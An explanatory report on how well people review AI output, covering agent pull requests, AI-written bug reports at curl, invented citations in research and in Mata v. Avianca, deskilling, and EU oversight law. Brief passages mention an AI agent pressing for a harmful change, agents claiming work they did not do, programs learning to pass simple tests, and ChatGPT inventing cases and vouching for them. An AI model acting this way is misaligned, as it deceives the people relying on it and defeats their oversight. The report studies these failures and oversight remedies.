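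Rejections are no better than approvals as a measure of how many errors reviewers catch. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents. Only 35.7% showed a visible technical failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no recorded reason. Counting every rejection as a caught error could overstate the total almost threefold. Some rejections do prevent harm. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an AI agent had pressed for.

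### What later repairs reveal

If reviewers miss more errors in agents' code, developers should have to repair it more often. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 public projects over 13 months. Developers changed or removed both kinds of code at similar overall rates, but they made changes meant to correct something at a 46% higher rate in agents' code. Agents' code also introduced more security weaknesses.

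The repair burden was heavier in projects that merged more code without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a repair burden about 6% higher. At that rate, a project that merges half of its pull requests unreviewed would have a burden about 26% higher than one that merges a tenth of them unreviewed. This is the closest these records come to showing that review catches errors, but it is only a correlation. A project that skips reviews may also write fewer tests or give its agents vaguer instructions.

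Other researchers found agents' code no worse than human code, or slightly better. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and found that human-written pull requests contained such changes slightly more often than agents' did. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed Claude Code's contributions 32% less often than human ones.

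Much of this disagreement may come from how the researchers measured repairs. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared agents' code with human code by 88 reasonable methods, using 854,139 lines from 215 projects. The agents were of two kinds. Developers supervised the first kind, mostly GitHub Copilot, and its code tended to remain unchanged longer than human code by every method.

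For Devin, an agent that works with more autonomy, the results depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single later change can rewrite thousands of lines, which this method counts as thousands of observations. When the researchers accounted for lines in the same project being related, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

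Deciding why someone changed a line is also difficult. Many studies search the descriptions of changes for words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues measured how well this method agrees with human judgement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38, while language models scored about 0.7, close to the agreement between two people. This weakens the two studies more favourable to agents, because both used keywords to identify bug fixes. The extra corrective work that Xia and Miller found is uncertain too, because it also depended on the classification method when Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on other data.

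The evidence is therefore too mixed to say whether agents' merged code contains more errors than human code. Code can also survive unchanged either because it is correct or because nobody uses it. Histories of merged code record only what got past the reviewers. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would also need to know how many errors the reviewers stopped.

### Bug reports at curl

Maintainers of open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, also have to review claims about code they have already published. The best-documented example is curl, a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, often writes publicly about the reports the project receives.

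Before the recent flood of reports, the workload was manageable. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes three or four reports of possible security flaws arriving each week, which a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed. One report could take from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person.

AI invented some of these reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk from October, shows one that described a crash in a function that doesn't exist and included made-up output from a debugging tool. Such a report combines both failures of review, because it takes almost no effort to produce and its technical detail makes it look as if someone ran the program. The maintainers could expose the fraud by looking for the function, but they had to repeat this work for every new report.

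LWN, a news site that covers free software, describes what Stenberg tried. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports because it received too many worthless ones.

According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), the invented reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, but the maintainers' work became harder. Hundreds of new reports arrived within a few months, all showing signs of AI use. Most were accurate, and many included a working demonstration of the problem, which lets the maintainers check the claim without relying on the argument. The reports were also hundreds of lines long and often repetitive.

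Accurate reports take more time because maintainers have to understand each one, reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could use it. Stenberg rejects the suggestion that they should ignore AI-written reports, because a real weakness endangers users whether a person or an AI found it.

Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026 records about ten reports arriving each day for several days that month. That is about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. If each report had taken only four hours of one person's time, each member of the seven-person team of 2025 would have had to spend almost six hours every day to keep up.

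The curl project responded by letting the public help check minor flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from October 26, people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More serious flaws stay private until a fix is ready. Stenberg admitted that each report still takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. He judged the change unavoidable because the key maintainers were overloaded and the project had to act "to survive".

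The maintainers also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Naito proposes a similar cap on submissions, on a larger scale, for patent offices and journals. Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had produced, which would make the curl team the first people to examine those changes properly.

In November, the maintainers had an unusually clear test of one system's output. They had enrolled curl in OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for security flaws, and it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

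| Maintainers' verdict | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had therefore found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, but was right about the security risk in only 11%. Part of the gap arose because the maintainers had recently decided to stop treating very unlikely problems as vulnerabilities. A reader who checked only whether each bug existed would still have approved 36 findings whose main claim was wrong.

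The fix proposed in the finding that was completely wrong would have replaced correct code with a version that had the weakness the finding described. The maintainers noticed because they knew the code well, but many users of such a scanner would not have that knowledge.

These numbers show how many reports the maintainers accepted and rejected, but not how many of those decisions were wrong. If a tired maintainer dismissed a real vulnerability as an ordinary bug, it would appear among the 36. Handling minor reports in public reduces this risk somewhat, because anyone can dispute the verdict.

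The pace has since varied. Stenberg's report of November 21, 2026 describes a calmer week with eight new reports, and the maintainers confirmed none of them as a vulnerability. Public reporting had also attracted many newcomers who offered fixes, often with help from AI, so he was spending more time reviewing their code.

Stenberg reported on December 5, 2026, that OSS-Scanner had just sent another 25 findings, all of low severity. The team postponed them until after a release planned for the following Wednesday, when it also had to publish 19 confirmed vulnerabilities. The maintainers use AI tools to help check contributions, but a person still reviews and approves every one.

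### Research papers and their reviewers

Much AI research consists of writing code, and review of that code seems to be declining too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from public AI research projects. In a fixed group of active projects, the median share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author fell to 40%. Reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. If AI has made the average change longer, the drop in comments exaggerates any loss of attention, because a reviewer who writes three comments on every change will then write fewer per line.

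In peer review, researchers assess a scientific paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and some have begun to delegate this work to language models. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that time pressure played a part.

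More recent figures are higher. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as entirely AI-written. The true share is unknown because the estimate depends on the company's own detector. Some researchers may also have read the paper and formed a view before having a model write the review. But an editor can no longer assume that a person checked the argument for each review received.

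Invented references are a more direct sign of missing checks, because a reader can often expose one with a quick search. In January 2026, GPTZero, another seller of detection software, reported at least 100 of them in about 50 papers, roughly 1% of those accepted the previous year by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The authors and several reviewers had passed each paper. An invented reference shows that nobody in the process had looked up that source, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong. Reviewers have traditionally concentrated on the method rather than the bibliography.

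Conferences and archives have responded with rules about disclosure, responsibility and volume. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose substantial use of language models, holds them responsible for the results, and can reject papers from anyone who breaks these rules. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them. It has since introduced a limit of two submissions a month. Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and relying on honesty failed at curl within a few reports. The submission limit reduces the number of papers to check, whoever wrote them.

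### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent these citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it contained several hundred decisions from many countries, involving both lawyers and people who represented themselves.

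A filing enters Charlotin's database only if someone noticed the fabricated material, a court wrote about it, and Charlotin learned of the decision. The count therefore leaves out fabrications that nobody detected or that a lawyer quietly corrected. It can grow because more people rely on AI, judges have learned to look for fabrications, or more readers send in cases. It also can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain fabrications without the total number of those filings.

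In Mata v. Avianca, an early American case, such citations got past several people. In 2023, Steven Schwartz, Roberto Mata's lawyer in an injury suit against the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT to find precedents for a filing, and it supplied decisions that did not exist. To check one of them, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca trusted Schwartz's research and did not look up the cases. The rules required his signature, which made him a reviewer of the filing, but his approval was no evidence that the cited cases existed.

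Avianca's lawyers were the first to notice the problem. They could not find several of the decisions and told the court. Judge Kevin Castel could not find them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz and LoDuca then had a clear warning and a simple way to check the cases, but they submitted texts that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for help, but faulted them for abandoning their responsibilities and standing by the false cases after the court had questioned them.

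Anyone with access to a legal database could have checked each citation in minutes, so neither high volume nor an argument too subtle to refute explains this failure. Mata's lawyers each assumed that someone or something else had checked the citations. Avianca's lawyers had reason to doubt the filing, and their client would benefit if they found a fault. When the other side has no lawyer, the judge and the court's staff may be the only people with a reason to check the citations.

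## Studies of reviewers at work and of the rules that require them

To learn why reviewers work as they do and what the job is like, researchers have to ask them or watch them.

### How AI changes the reviewer's job

In *Like drinking from a firehose*, a 2026 comment article from Victoria University of Wellington, Tate and Yang describe how work has shifted from the people who write documents to the experts who check them. Someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang estimate that the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have reversed.

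The reversal can happen even if each report takes the reviewer no longer than before. Suppose a report used to take the writer 32 hours and the reviewer 8. If AI cuts the writer's part to half an hour, the reviewer's share of the total time rises from 20% to 94%, although she still spends 8 hours. Her workload grows if the drafts get worse, or if the writer uses the time saved to send her more of them.

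In the organisations Tate and Yang spoke with, overloaded experts suffered from burnout and low job satisfaction, and many left. Some reviewers let material through because they couldn't keep up. Tate and Yang warn that more junior colleagues, who trust AI more readily, may replace the experts and approve material quickly. Companies that hire fewer juniors will also train fewer future experts. The article draws on an industry panel for business students and conversations with organisations, and doesn't give the number of people involved. Its account of how a reviewing job can deteriorate is plausible, but it can't show how common this is, and the warning about junior staff is a prediction.

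People who grade answers for training also look for ways to save effort. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. When graders do this, the developer receives another model's preferences labeled as human ratings.

### What developers check and what they skip

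Software developers are the best-studied reviewers of AI agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

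Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

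Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They did not measure how many approval requests each developer faced, so the better-informed group may have reviewed less closely because it had more requests to get through.

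Most of the developers (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding code they hadn't written. Half said they sometimes approved code without fully understanding it to save the time of a rewrite, and 46% feared being blamed for code that they only partly understood or no longer saw as their own.

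Interviews give a better idea of how developers decide that a quick check is enough. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 developers described their work with agents in July and August 2025. The researchers identified four shortcuts:

- Developers read the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
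- They skim summaries, function names or diagrams for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when the technology is new to them.

Earlier evidence shows how the first two can fail. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim work they haven't done, and the programs that Wen and colleagues studied became better at passing the simple tests people write. Trust in an agent's work in an unfamiliar area is harder to correct, because more effort doesn't supply the missing knowledge. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another took agreement between two agents as a sign that both were right, although both could have made the same error.

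Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and they are reasonable for a throwaway prototype. Some developers avoided them when the code was important. One, who worked on code other teams relied on, read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews show that some developers take these shortcuts but not how many do.

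Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, relied less on memory because they watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They then used what they learned to analyse Reddit discussions. Developers on Reddit coped by planning more carefully, saving instructions they would otherwise have to repeat, and having other agents do some of the supervising. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 12% relied on another AI tool to review code, so the people who discuss their methods online may not be typical.

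Self-reports are good evidence of how tired or rushed people feel and of habits they know they have, but poor evidence of performance. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster, though it had made them 19% slower. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review but could not say how many had passed unnoticed.

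Wu and colleagues excluded 380 of the 583 submissions to their survey, mostly because people had answered implausibly fast. Five submissions came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. The remaining respondents might still have understated their carelessness, which would make the 64% figure too low. But approving an action without close review isn't always careless, since a developer may have good reason to approve a familiar command quickly.

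### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Developers' complaint that checking is harder than it looks is old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the most influential statement of the problem, considers industrial plants whose designers automate everything they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

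The operator also has trouble judging the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it decides faster or better than she does, so she cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, she has no sound basis for doing this, and Bainbridge concluded that the operator "has been given an impossible task".

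Her second argument is that automation deprives operators of practice. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they lose that skill when they stop. Automation leaves them less skilled even though emergencies require more skill than normal operation. Operators also need a feel for the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get one, but someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. The first people to monitor automated plants could rely on their experience of running them by hand, which their successors would not have. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

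These arguments apply to some reviewers of AI output more than others. The vigilance argument fits someone who watches an agent run for hours better than someone who reads draft after draft, because the second reviewer always has something to look at. The "impossible task" argument fails where an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with the factors of a large number. The argument about practice applies more widely, because most expert reviewers learned to judge work by doing that work themselves.

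Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents in a position paper, which draws on other people's research and reports no new data. They summarize their view as "Oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents make the old problem worse because the user must pursue her own goal and supervise at the same time, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. People who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skills that supervision requires.

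They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these would help, but using them takes the attention and skill that are in decline, and no display can fix the fatigue of a long session.
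- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety policies require oversight now.

Mitchell and colleagues' slogan joins two claims, which weakens their argument. Using AI may erode a person's skill because she stops doing the task herself, and supervising AI may wear down her attention. Much of the evidence they cite on skill concerns using AI, not supervising it. A radiologist who reviews an AI system's readings in the morning can still practice by reading scans unaided in the afternoon. Some of their evidence on developers also comes from an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, so the two papers don't independently support the same conclusion.

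### Did colonoscopists lose their skill?

The most direct test of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A reviewer who has to catch what a system missed needs the same ability to find things unaided, although these doctors were not reviewing finished AI output.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. It marked suspected growths on the screen on some days and was off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%)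 after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggested that the heavier workload could explain the decline. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

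Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the change in workload and other limitations. They had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

Their figures for examinations with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A busier schedule, a group of patients with fewer adenomas, or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would each lower detection both with and without AI, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

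A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

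| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the final phase, and some performed few examinations during that phase. The Norwegian doctors were no longer using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, which would fit Osmani's suggestion about habits.

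AI's benefit can also wear off during a working day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day but only 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Repeated alerts may have tired the doctors until they stopped responding, but they did no worse than without AI.

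There is very little evidence on people who never learned to work without the machine, the group Bainbridge would have worried about most. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that training with AI improved later performance, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five trials, calls unaided performance after such training the priority for future research.

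### What European law requires of overseers

Lawmakers have meanwhile made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system and its instructions must enable overseers to:

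- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

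Article 14's duty on automation bias covers only awareness of the bias, not resistance to it. In Skitka's experiment, awareness reduced one type of automation error but not the other. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate or time per case. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and still give them 48 seconds for each decision. A court might find that such oversight was not effective, but nobody yet knows what standard it would apply.

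These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. McClune complains that nobody has told companies exactly how to comply. Researchers won't be able to study compliance with Article 14 until the duties apply.

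### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, had already argued that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some insist that officials be free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

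1. Governments rely on human oversight to protect the public from faulty algorithms.
2. People cannot provide the oversight that these policies call for. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and bring in biases of their own.
3. The requirement therefore leaves the faults in place while making the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt systems that they should have rejected.
4. When a system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

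Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it through a democratic process.

The second premise is too strong if it covers every kind of review. The olympiad graders caught most wrong proofs, and people working with an AI identified birds better than the people or the AI did alone. The premise is more convincing for the decisions Green had in mind, in which an official gets a risk score and may never learn whether it was right. The third premise is the hardest to test, because it concerns what agencies would have done without the rule. Confirming it would take evidence that officials approved a doubtful system because a person would be checking it.

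An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, supports the second premise in the case of discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender but were still affected by the professionals' own prejudices.

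The choice of system can matter more than the choice of reviewers. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply for jobs, and a biased system recommends men for 70% of the jobs. Reviewers follow 80% of its recommendations and decide the rest themselves, choosing men in 60% of those cases. Men then get 68% of the jobs. A fair system with the same reviewers would reduce that to 52%, while unbiased reviewers using the biased system would reduce it only to 66%.

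In interviews after the experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Even with guidance, discrimination is hard to see one case at a time, because each recommendation can look reasonable even if hundreds of them together show a pattern of discrimination. The result is therefore stronger evidence against case-by-case approval than against auditing, where an auditor could compare outcomes for men and women. The decisions also affected no real applicants, and an employer who feared a lawsuit might check recommendations more carefully.

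### Institutional design and accountability

Some scholars accept Green's evidence about individuals but think institutions can compensate for the weaknesses it shows. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies deal with fallible officials by making them give reasons, limiting their terms and having several people decide together, and he proposes similar principles for people who oversee AI. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want overseers to have expertise, rewards for careful work and no stake in approving the output.

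Laux and Green both want institutions to stop relying on one person's vigilance, but they differ over whether an agency should have to prove that oversight works before it may use the system. Laux's approach takes more people and more time, which is a serious drawback if reviewers are already the bottleneck. Adding reviewers would also help little if they all defer to the same recommendation.

The other main reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several more, such as justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects and having someone to hold responsible. A benefits officer who rarely corrects the algorithm may still be able to hear an applicant out and, if she understands the refusal, explain it. An accuracy test wouldn't measure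 that contribution.

Holding the overseer responsible is fair only if she could have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing with invented cases in Mata v. Avianca, could have looked them up in minutes. A reviewer with 48 seconds for each decision doesn't have time to check, so whoever set the pace is responsible.

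## Tests of methods meant to help reviewers

Capping output gives reviewers more time for each item, but it also means producing less. Most other remedies are meant to help reviewers use their existing time better, by changing how they read or what they see, or by giving part of the checking to a machine.

### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing means making reviewers think about a case themselves instead of going along with the AI. In an influential test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI recommended and explained an answer, identifying the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw this advice at once. The forcing designs required others to decide first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button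 to see it.

| Participants | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient over all meals |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, though they would still have done better without the AI on the meals where it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also departed from the AI more often when it was right. Since a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, the figures imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

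Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On the full task, which included choosing the substitute, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited when the AI was wrong.

Forcing is a remedy for persuasion, but it makes the volume problem slightly worse because it takes time. If a 30-second wait lengthened each four-minute check in the earlier example, the 20 reviewers would read about 1,780 outputs a day instead of 2,000. To stop as many errors as before, they would have to catch 79% of the errors they saw, up from 70%.

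Later tests have been less encouraging. In the heart-sounds trial, doctors who committed to an answer first did no better than the others. In three experiments reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When they could choose whether to see the AI's advice, they asked for it on 27% of the pairs and mostly followed it, but did no better overall than when they always saw it.

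In the third experiment, people judged each pair alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The published shares of each kind of decision imply these rates:

| When people saw the AI's answer | AI errors caught | Right AI answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 72% | 6.0% | 92.3% |
| Only after disagreeing with it | 62% | 4.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in final accuracy could be due to chance, and sensitivity, $d'$, is about 2.1 in the first row and 2.0 in the second. People who judged first caught fewer of the AI's errors, although forcing is meant to help them catch more. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person's first answer was wrong too, and because the two agreed, the person had no prompt to look again.

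Another method is to make reviewers answer questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both.

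The group that answered questions about assumptions did significantly better than the what-if group, but not significantly better than the control group, which answered no questions. One adjusted analysis even associated the assumption questions with less accurate feedback than in the control group. The abstract still presents them as the most effective at reducing overreliance, while participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Neither the abstract nor the participants' opinion is a good reason to adopt either kind.

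*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) reports that measures against overreliance on AI have generally had mixed results. Some seem to increase overreliance by implying that the AI is better suited to the task than it is.

One explanation for the mixed results is that forcing people to think can only bring out knowledge they have and aren't using. Participants in the meal experiment had plenty of unused knowledge, since those without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the difficult cases and those given immediate advice in only 8%. Forcing would help less when a reviewer thinks hard and still can't judge the answer, or doubts her own judgement when the AI's answer differs from hers.

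### Telling reviewers which answers to doubt

An organisation can direct reviewers' attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, instead of asking them to think more about everything. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of doctors given faulty ChatGPT advice.

Seventy-two physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. All had training in AI, at least 10 hours according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. The experimenters had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light.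 This rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders didn't know which group each doctor was in. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it was about 15 points on each. In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered doctors' scores by about 28 points per faulty case, so the signals may have prevented roughly half of that drop. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 7.6 points.

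The average over six cases doesn't show whether doctors rejected more bad advice, trusted good advice more, or both. It also doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light is more than a "nudge", because a red light gives the doctor a second opinion from three other models. That opinion helps if those models can recognise the error. Experimenters wrote the errors in this trial, but when ChatGPT makes an error by itself, similar models may make it too, and the doctor would then see a green light next to a wrong answer.

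Still, a traffic light takes a second to read, so it is one of the few remedies that could help with both high volume and persuasive wrong arguments. Reviewers could use it to decide where to spend their time and to be wary of arguments in which they can't find a flaw.

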